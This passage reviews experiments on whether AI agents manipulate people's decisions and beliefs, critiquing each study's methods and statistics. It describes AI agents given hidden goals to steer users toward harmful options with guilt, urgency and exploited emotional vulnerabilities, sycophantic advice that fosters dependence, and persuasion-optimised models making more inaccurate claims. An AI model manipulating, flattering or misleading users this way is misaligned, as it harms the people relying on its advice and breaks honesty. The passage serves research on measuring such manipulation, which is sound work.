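*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI agent with a hidden aim could lead people to worse choices. The 233 participants each worked through three imaginary situations, either financial (such as buying a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as a conflict with a close friend). The researchers gave each situation four options and designed one to be the best. Participants rated the options out of ten, discussed them with an agent based on GPT-4o for at least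 ten turns, and rated them again.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of three agents. The neutral agent was instructed to serve the user's interests. The manipulative agent secretly promoted one of the harmful options, earning 100 points for that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the best. The strategy-equipped agent had the same aim as the manipulative agent, plus a list of psychological tactics such as guilt and urgency.

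| Decisions | Agent | Shifted to a harmful option | Shifted to the best option | Change in rating of best option | Change in rating of promoted option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | +1.00 | +0.21 |
| Financial | Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | −0.60 | +1.50 |
| Financial | Strategy-equipped | 59.6% | 4.4% | −1.34 | +1.66 |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | +1.03 | −0.29 |
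| Emotional | Manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% | −0.17 | +1.44 |
| Emotional | Strategy-equipped | 41.5% | 13.0% | −0.28 | +0.62 |

(The neutral agent promoted nothing; its last column concerns the option that the other agents promoted. A shift to a harmful option includes a move from one harmful option to another.)

The manipulative agents raised the share of bad choices by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision. But 28.3% of financial choices (first row) also shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with an agent meant to help, so a before-and-after comparison without a control group would have exaggerated the harm from manipulation.

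Sabour and colleagues gave all three agents the same options, which were deliberately unequal in quality. The manipulative agents always pushed people towards a harmful option, while the neutral agent tried to help them find the best one. The difference between the groups therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. In the emotional decisions, the rating of the best option fell by only 0.17 points with the manipulative agent and rose by 1.03 with the neutral agent, so the neutral group's rise accounts for most of the 1.20-point gap. The 1.44-point rise in the rating of the option that the manipulative agent promoted is better evidence of harmful influence.

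The experiment has no group that rated the options twice without talking to an AI, so its results can't separate help from drift in the neutral group's change. It would also be useful to add an agent with the same concealed rewards but the best option as its target. Comparing it with the existing manipulative agent would give a flip rate and show whether people follow a determined agent as far toward the best option as toward a worse one.

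Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, because the list of tactics added little. However, the manipulative agent without the list was also told to reason about users' emotions and personality vulnerabilities, so it may well have found similar tactics on its own. The estimates are also consistent with a difference of more than ten points in either direction, because each group made only about 115 decisions per domain, three from each person.

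"Emotional" describes the subject of these decisions, not the participants' condition. Participants read about someone else's quarrel, and the researchers had screened out people with current mental or physical illness to protect them. The researchers didn't check whether the agents changed anyone's mood, so the experiment shows that an agent can influence decisions about emotional problems, but not that the influence worked through emotion. Fewer participants shifted to harmful options in the emotional decisions, but this doesn't show that people are safer with such decisions, because the options were different and participants already rated the best one higher before the conversation.

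### Harmful and prosocial incentives in PUPPET

People seeking advice about their own lives bring real feelings to the conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation by letting 1,035 participants choose a question that mattered in everyday life, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. They call their framework PUPPET. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated it again.

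The researchers randomly assigned participants to an agent with a harmful hidden incentive, a prosocial one, or none. A harmful incentive might be to make a lonely user more dependent on the AI, and the matching prosocial one would be to support the user's well-being. In each group, half the agents received the participant's profile, including personality and values.

Agents with harmful incentives changed beliefs significantly more than those with prosocial ones. Personalisation made no significant difference overall (p = 0.350), or when the incentive was harmful (p = 0.771) or prosocial (p = 0.303). Shen and colleagues suggest that the model was already persuasive enough without the profile. However, individual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With roughly 170 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between groups is close to 5 points, so personalisation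 could still have a modest effect. The profile also came from a single questionnaire, which reveals much less about a person than an assistant could learn in a year.

Agents without a hidden incentive provide a check on drift. When such an agent had the participant's profile, beliefs fell by 0.5 points on average, which is indistinguishable from no change. Without the profile, they rose by 3.45 points (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 6.56). A second statistical test narrowly failed to confirm that rise, so it may be due to chance. All these participants still had a conversation, so the results don't show how beliefs would have changed if people had simply answered twice.

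PUPPET did not hold outcome quality fixed. Participants rated beliefs instead of choosing between options, and the harmful and prosocial agents had different aims, so the better and worse advice also differed in content. That makes it hard to say why harmful incentives had the larger effect. Ratings may have had less room to change in the prosocial direction. If someone's initial rating of the statement that overworking can improve life outcomes is 20, it can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. The comparison of personalised and generic agents is easier to interpret because the incentive stays the same and only the profile varies.

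As in Sabour's experiment, the checks covered the agent's behavior, not the participant's emotions. Human annotators confirmed on a sample of conversations that the model had pursued its assigned incentive and used the profile when it had one. Shen and colleagues also tried four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion, but none of the scores tracked how much people's beliefs changed. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Even the highest correlation explains only about a fifth of the variation between people, so estimating belief change from a transcript is still a poor substitute for asking the person.

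## Dependence and social context

The experiments on timing and emotion lasted minutes, but a manager may talk to the same assistant every weekday for a year. By then, the manager may approve a contract partly because they like the assistant, or because they no longer make decisions without it. The views of other people or AI systems can also affect the decision.

### Measuring dependence apart from satisfaction

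To detect dependence, researchers look for behaviour and feelings that satisfaction can't explain. One sign is that a person seeks more contact while enjoying it less, which addiction research describes as a gap between *wanting* and *liking*. Others are distress when access ends and more deference than the adviser's record justifies. Frequent use doesn't show dependence, because people also return to things that serve them well. Satisfaction ratings don't show it either, because a dependent user may be happy or unhappy.

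Deference is the easiest of these to check against a standard. Suppose a manager working alone picks the better of two suppliers 75% of the time, an assistant does so 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If m is the manager's accuracy and a is the assistant's, the chance that the assistant is right when the two disagree is

a(1 − m) / [a(1 − m) + m(1 − a)] = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.30) = 33%.

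A manager who gives way in 80% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, will choose correctly only 63% of the time, less often than when working alone. If the assistant's accuracy were 90%, it would be right in 75% of disagreements, and giving way would usually be sensible. Whether giving way this often is dependence or good judgement can therefore vary with the assistant's accuracy.

Managers may also know which of their opinions are shaky and defer only on those. Comparing the quality of their final decisions with the quality of decisions they make alone is therefore better than counting how often they defer.

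### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied wanting, liking and distress in 2,028 British adults. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

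The versions differed in how hard the model tried to form a relationship. Kirk and colleagues controlled this with a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers that they multiplied by a dose, λ, between −1 and +1, and added to the model's internal activity. At high doses, the model expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences, confided in users and showed an interest in them. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Participants can talk a model out of a written instruction more easily, and an instruction, though simpler, doesn't come in measured doses. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier chats.

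The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0), in points on 100-point scales:

| Participants' rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful the AI was, average over the month | +0.2 |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.3 |
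| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Participants gradually came to like the warmer versions less and the colder ones more. Meanwhile, sadness at parting rose by about 1.9 points a week in all groups, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. This is the expected pattern if people can want something more without liking it more. However, most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may be a reaction to the ending rather than an attachment that grew steadily over the month.

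Attachment peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (0.5) and was lower at full strength, perhaps because people find excessive emotion from a machine off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponds to a dose of about 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to either extreme. An experiment that compared only the warmest and coldest versions would have understated the effect of a moderately friendly assistant.

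They also sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, because about a quarter of people would fall into this group if both trends were random and unrelated. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern (p = 0.025, one-sided test). When the conversations were also personal, it was about one more for every 11.

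To check self-reports against behaviour, the study let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end, and 44% did. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high in the four-week trial as in the single-conversation trial, which implies a rate of about 28% after a single conversation. But people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, and a goodbye can be just politeness. People also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest version of the AI, and 16% of those who did felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

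Four weeks with a warmer AI had no detectable effect on emotional health (estimate 0, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). So participants' growing wish for contact did not seem to reflect a benefit they were getting from it.

Participants also reported how much they relied on the AI, including whether they acted on its advice. Warmth raised reported reliance by only 2.7 points, while discussing personal matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6. Memory of earlier chats had little effect on most outcomes. None of these measures shows whether people attached to an AI follow recommendations they would otherwise reject.

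### Signs of dependence in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge*, looked for dependence in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from a single week in December 2025. After a first screening, another Claude model graded the conversations from "none" to "severe" on three ways in which they could distort a user's judgement:

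| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations with a severe rating |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral questions to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% |

Sharma and colleagues call these distortion *potential*, because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or does next. They found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then came back to say "it wasn't me". They detected no cases of actual distortion of value judgements, though users who regret a decision may never return to tell the AI about it.

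Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

Conversations also had the potential to distort the user's judgement more often when the user treated the AI as an authority, was attached to it, relied on it to function or was in a vulnerable state. In general, this potential was more common when any of these factors was more severe. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

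Users seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief also scored above average, as we would expect if they hadn't noticed. Conversations with signs that users' actions or value judgements had actually been distorted scored well below average, but the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, so the low ratings are not surprising.

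A developer that trained on such ratings might therefore reward dependence. Sharma and colleagues tested this more directly with a preference model (the kind of reward model used in RLHF) and 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. They generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one the preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed, so the model neither strongly favoured such answers nor discouraged them.

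### What transcripts cannot show

The Claude data do not establish that attachment makes people hand over their judgement. The data would look much the same if people decided to hand it over first and became attached later, or if a crisis caused both.

The subject of the conversation could also produce the pattern. Suppose 80% of attached users' conversations are about relationships, compared with 10% of other users', and the rest are about software. If potential distortion appears in 8% of conversations about relationships and 1% of those about software, it would appear in 6.6% of attached users' conversations and 1.7% of other users', even if attachment had no effect.

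The definitions of authority projection and value judgement distortion also overlap somewhat. A user who tells Claude "you know better than me" shows moderate authority projection, and one who writes "I only trust your ethical guidance" shows a severe distortion of value judgement. The same model graded both from the same transcript, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. The graders agreed with people reasonably well. The headline figure is that over 95% of grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale because a "moderate" would count as agreeing with a "severe".

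Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow users from one conversation to the next. They also don't know how the same users would have rated a less distorting answer. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, argues that influence depends on the user, the context and the length of exposure, and that measuring it properly requires randomised trials with people. The Claude study is still valuable because it estimates how often these patterns occur in ordinary use, which a trial can't easily do.

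### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues randomised the AI's behaviour in a live experiment (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). The 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version of the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (instructions from an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

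On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more, thought its answers were better, and rated themselves 0.61 points more likely to use it again for similar questions.

The experiment had no neutral version, so it doesn't show how much of the 1.03-point difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral version hard to write. It also isn't clear which group judged the conflicts better, because only the participants knew what had happened.

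Two further experiments with 1,605 people avoided that second problem by using fixed stories in which a Reddit community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Participants imagined themselves as the narrator and read a single reply. The sycophantic reply raised their sense of being right by 2.07 points in one experiment and 1.55 in the other. It therefore moved them away from an outside standard, although that standard was the community's opinion.

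The evidence for dependence is weaker than the title of Cheng and colleagues' paper suggests. They measured dependence by asking people, after one exchange, whether they would come back. Those who wanted to return also rated the answers more highly. Planning to return to an adviser who seemed helpful shows satisfaction rather than dependence, even if the help was bad. To show dependence, the researchers would have to follow people for long enough to see whether they stopped consulting friends or kept returning after the appeal wore off.

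### Testing whether attachment wins approval

Kirk's trial randomised warmth but did not end with a decision, while Cheng's experiments changed the advice itself. A researcher could test whether a relationship makes people easier to influence by randomising their contact with an AI for several weeks and then giving everyone the same recommendation.

Half the managers would spend four weeks with a warm assistant and half with a neutral one. Both assistants would do the same work and make the same number of mistakes, since managers might otherwise trust the warm one because it was more accurate. At the end, both assistants would send an identically worded recommendation for one of two equally good suppliers, chosen by coin flip.

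Suppose the flip rate is 30 points with the neutral assistant and 40 with the warm one. The warm contact then adds 10 points. With 2,000 managers, about as many as in Kirk's trial, the 95% confidence interval for that effect would run from about 2 to 18 points. The researcher should ask every manager for a decision, including those who stopped chatting, because more managers may leave the neutral assistant than the warm one.

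A few additions would make the result easier to interpret:

- A moderately warm version, because attachment in Kirk's trial peaked at a moderate dose.
- A recommendation from an unfamiliar assistant, for a random half of each group. If warm contact raises the flip rate only for the familiar assistant, the cause is probably the relationship and not a general readiness to trust AI.
- Some pairs in which one supplier is clearly worse, to see whether warm contact reduces the managers' discernment or only makes them more lenient towards the assistant.

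Friendliness in people is some evidence of good intentions, since a friend who cares about you is less likely to recommend a bad supplier to earn a commission. But this experiment sets the assistant's warmth at random, so warmth is unrelated to the quality of the advice. Managers who follow the warm assistant further are applying a rule that works with friends to a setting where warmth is not evidence of good advice. Outside the laboratory, a developer chooses the tone and can make an assistant warmer without making it more loyal to the user.

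### Who people think they are talking to

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung that varied only who participants believed they were talking to. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI chatbot and others to another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial opinion.

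People argued back less and were persuaded more when they thought they were talking to an AI. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. Tomaino's explanation is that people saw little point in arguing with something they thought they couldn't persuade. Tomaino gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

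Whether an adviser can change its mind has no bearing on whether its arguments are sound. If people don't raise objections because the adviser can't change its mind, they lose a chance to find flaws in its arguments, which is a concern if manipulation is defined by insufficient reflection. But people also argue back to avoid admitting that they are wrong, so arguing less might make them more open to good arguments. A researcher could test this by having the model argue for correct answers with some people and incorrect answers with others, as in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues. If the AI label raises agreement equally for correct and incorrect answers, it makes people more lenient but no better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

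The explanation also needs a test, because the label was randomly assigned but the amount of arguing was not. The researcher could require a random half of participants to write two objections before giving their final opinion. If the difference between the AI-label and human-label groups disappeared in that half, that would support Tomaino's account.

A rival explanation is that people treat an AI label as evidence about the source. Stanford University (2025) reports a study by Tormala and Lu, who found that people are more receptive to opposing messages when told that an AI wrote them. People considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. The label would have been poor evidence in Tomaino's experiments, where the model's only task was to persuade.

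Random labels matter here because persuasion can also affect what people believe about the other side. FBK Magazine describes a debate experiment in which people who believed their opponent was an AI were more inclined to agree with it. The researchers could not tell whether the belief led people to agree or whether agreeing led them to believe their opponent was an AI.

Telling people that a reply came from an AI doesn't always change how much it influences them. In one of Cheng's experiments with fixed stories, participants were told at random that the reply came from a person or from an AI. They trusted the supposed AI less and thought its reply was worse, but the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* similarly reports that belief fell among 955 people who discussed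 a doubtful belief with GPT-4o, whether or not they recognised that they were talking to an AI.

Cheng's result is compatible with Tomaino's. Cheng's participants read one reply and could not argue with it, so a label that works by discouraging argument could have little effect. That can't be the full explanation, since the people in the conspiracy experiment did have a conversation, though it lasted only two rounds. Cheng's result also shows that trust is a poor measure of influence. A company that surveyed its managers might find that they distrust the assistant and wrongly conclude that its advice has little effect on them.

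### When several AI agents agree

The Friday message told the manager that everyone else had agreed. A company could produce the same effect with several AI agents instead of colleagues. One agent could check the price, another the delivery record and a third the legal terms, and all three could then recommend approval.

Agreement can be good evidence. If each agent picks the better of two suppliers 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the odds that an agreed choice is right are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If all three are copies of one model that always give the same answer, their agreement adds nothing and the probability stays at 70%. Even partial copying removes most of the benefit. If the agents share a single answer half the time and judge independently otherwise, the probability is only 76%:

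(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7³) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 0.76.

So a manager should ask where the agents' opinions came from before counting them. A researcher could test whether managers do this by using cases in which three agents agree. The researcher would truthfully tell some managers that the agents are copies of one model, and others that they are separately built models whose errors are known to be unrelated. Managers who respond to evidence should shift much further toward the agents' opinion in the second case. If they shift equally far in both, the number of agents is influencing them regardless of how much evidence their agreement provides.

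Three agents also tend to supply three arguments, and a manager may reasonably find three arguments more convincing than one. The researcher could remove this difference by giving every manager the same three arguments in the same words, either in one message from a single agent or in three messages from different agents, with one argument in each. A higher approval rate with three agents would then be due to the apparent agreement.

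People follow a group because of social pressure as well as evidence. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, yet people went along with the actors about a third of the time. They did so less often when they wrote their answers privately. The actors' answers were the same evidence in both cases, so the difference measures the pressure of answering in front of the group.

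The same comparison would work with AI agents. All the managers would read the same messages, then half would decide in a chat where the three agents can respond and half on a private form. More approvals of a bad contract in the chat than on the form would be a sign of social pressure from the agents.

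## What in the AI's messages changes minds: tactics and facts

Most of the experiments so far change the conditions of a decision and record what people choose. Researchers can also count the sentences in the AI's messages that put pressure on people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, using Gemini 3 Pro.

*Propensity* measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and *efficacy* measures how far people change their beliefs or actions after talking to it. A model can score high on one and low on the other. For example, an assistant might plead with every manager and persuade none of them.

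### Nine experiments in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and ran one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health in each country. They randomly assigned participants to three groups:

- The *cards* group read six static cards and did not talk to an AI.
- The *goal only* group talked to a model with a hidden goal, which was to win them over to one side. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
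- The *goal and tactics* group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

In the policy experiments, participants considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that leaves some people groggy and a slower one that doesn't.

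Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, read the cards or exchanged at least five messages with the model, and gave their view again. They were then asked for a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or seeing an adviser, and for part of a bonus, which they could donate to a campaign group, stake on their chosen funds or swap for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned at the end that the groups and products were fictitious.

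People who began on the opposite side from the model or cards "changed sides" if their rating crossed the midpoint. Everyone else "strengthened" their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. The study's counts give these percentages:

| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
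| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
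| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Talking to either model usually changed more minds than reading the cards, except in health. Telling the model to manipulate made much less difference. It had a clear effect on some beliefs in finance and health, but on none of the policy outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative tactics does not necessarily make a model more successful.

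That conclusion is reasonable, but the tactics may still have had a small effect. Before rounding, the group whose model had instructions to manipulate was ahead of the goal-only group on all twelve outcomes, though these results are not independent because the same people contributed to several of them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share of people who changed sides on policy runs from about −2 to 10 percentage points.

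The results also varied by country. Indian participants strengthened their views on policy and health less often than British and American participants, but were more willing to sign, donate or pay. A study that recorded only beliefs would have ranked the countries differently.

### A control group that also received one-sided material

The cards were one-sided. In finance, a participant saw three points for one fund and three against the other. The comparison therefore shows how much a one-sided conversation adds to one-sided reading, not how much the AI changed what people would have thought on their own.

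This matters most for the finding that the AI was least effective in health. Among people whose views could be strengthened, the model instructed to manipulate strengthened the views of 59% in health and 49% in finance. But the odds ratio against the cards was about 1.0 in health and 4.8 in finance, because the health cards were so effective. They looked like reviews from other users ("Worked in 2 hours!"), whereas the finance cards summarised analysts' opinions. The ranking might have changed if both domains had used the same kind of card.

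The model may also have performed worse in health. In that domain, participants in the goal-only group found it more repetitive and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with more than 4 in finance and policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made it cautious about health.

Efficacy also covers every kind of influence. A participant who moved money to the stable fund because the model explained diversification counts the same as one who moved it out of fear. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. The measure doesn't show harm either, because each pair of options involved a trade-off and neither was plainly worse.

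### Counting tactics with a language model

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by having another language model check every response in the policy experiments for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, disparaging another group, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, attempts to make people doubt the sources around them, and attempts to make them doubt their own perception.

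The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of responses from the model given only a goal. These rates are per response, so the share of people who met a tactic was higher. If the tactics had been spread at random over conversations of five responses, 84% of people in the manipulation group and 37% in the goal-only group would have met at least one.

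In the Friday message, such a judge would probably flag the statement that everyone else has agreed. It would miss the late hour and the worse contract, because neither appears as a manipulative sentence. Some definitions also require facts that a transcript may not contain. For example, an appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so the judge needs to know how large the danger really is.

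Akbulut and colleagues checked the judge in three ways. On clear examples that university experts had labelled, it was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with ordinary people only 57.3% of the time. Experts also reviewed a few of the hard cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the ordinary people.

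Akbulut and colleagues take the last result as a sign that the judge measures something more stable than lay opinion. But 0.15 is barely better than chance. The judge can detect blatant manipulation, but borderline cases may have no agreed answer. It seems to flag innocent text rarely. When the researchers simulated conversations with a model that simply tried to help, the judge flagged 1.9% of responses. So the gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably real, though neither figure is exact.

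### Why fear and guilt went with less change

The study also compared conversations with and without a given tactic. People were less likely to move towards the model's side when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had cast doubt on the sources around them or disparaged another group.

These are correlations, because nobody randomly assigned the tactics. The model chose them in response to what people wrote, and it may have appealed to fear when someone was resisting. Suppose half of all managers are sceptical and approve 30% of the time, while the others approve 70% of the time. The assistant tries to frighten 60% of the sceptics but only 20% of the others. Even if fear has no effect, approval will be 40% among the managers it tried to frighten and 57% among the rest. If fear raised the first group's approval by 10 points, to 50%, they would still approve less often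 than the rest.

The correlations also come only from the policy experiments. The researchers did not correct them for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

### What benchmarks can show

Benchmarks measure a model's propensity to manipulate and don't need human participants. *DarkBench* (2025) sent 660 prompts to each of 14 models and had other models check the answers for six manipulative design patterns, such as flattering users or trying to keep them talking. This makes it easy to compare models, or two versions of the same model, before anyone uses them.

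Its prompts were designed to provoke these patterns, so the rates do not show how often the patterns occur in ordinary use. The rates also do not show whether the patterns influence anyone. In PUPPET, scores from existing manipulation detectors did not correspond to how much people's beliefs changed.

Simulated users are not a good substitute for real participants. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the judge found tactics in 64.5% of the AI's responses when it was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it was not. Both rates were more than twice those with real people.

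Counting attempts can still be useful. FAR.AI's *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* argues that an attempt that seems to fail may create doubt, or may work on vulnerable people whom the test did not include. This matters most for topics such as terrorism, where even rare successes would be serious and an experiment on people would be unethical. A benchmark can show that a model makes such attempts, but a low score does not show that the model has little influence, because the most effective messages may contain none of the listed tactics.

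### Persuasion by facts

In the policy experiments, the model given only a goal changed nearly as many minds as the one told to manipulate, although it used far fewer tactics. Facts may explain much of its success. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. They randomly varied the instructions, asking some models to tell stories, some to appeal to people's moral values and others to concentrate on facts and evidence.

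An AI told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. An AI told to give information moved them by 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy. Moral appeals were less effective than the basic instruction to persuade, and so was *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens. Personalisation added less than half a point.

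Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of instructions, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims. Instructing a model to give information may also make it sound more confident or write more.

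When the AI made more claims, a smaller share of them was usually accurate. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate. One version of GPT-4o was 62% accurate when instructed to give information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. People in these conversations therefore received roughly three times as many accurate claims as average (15.5 instead of 4.7), but roughly seven times as many inaccurate ones (6.6 instead of 0.9).

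The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of saying more rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Training for persuasion had a similar side effect. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion, then had the system send the draft with the highest predicted effect out of at least 12. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points, added about one claim per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

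### Against debaters and canvassers

If AI persuades by supplying facts quickly, it should out-persuade people who argue well but type slowly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They could earn prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

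The AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with a chat unrelated to politics. The debaters moved them by 8.3 points, the canvassers by 6.9 and randomly chosen members of the public by 4.7. Forty-three of the debaters then spent another eight hours studying the AI, including what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they moved opinions by 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement.

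The AI had been sending 294-word messages almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore held some of the AIs to roughly the debaters' speed and length. These AIs lost their advantage over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage depends on how much it can write, because the restriction was randomly assigned. The researchers limited speed and length together, so the result does not show which matters more. A two-by-two experiment could separate them by including some AIs that write long messages slowly and others that write short ones immediately.

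It also doesn't prove that the number of claims determines persuasion. The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across 13 human and AI conditions the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well. But the restricted AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, who made fewer than five claims per conversation. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have been more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or used them better.

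In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The AI's instructions were to explain what a donation achieves, but the experiment does not show that these facts were responsible for the larger donations. Donors also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on emotional appeal and on pressing them to commit.

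### More reasons, or more than anyone can check

On one view, these results show rational persuasion working well. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interests and show them true evidence for it. On this view, a manager who learns twelve relevant facts about a supplier should be more willing to approve it than one who learns three, and it would be odd to call the difference manipulation. More facts also make it more likely that one addresses what the manager cares about.

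Some of the evidence fits the view that people think about the AI's arguments rather than agreeing unthinkingly. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment. Unthinking agreement should also fade quickly, but the AI's effect was still detectable five to ten months later, although it had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

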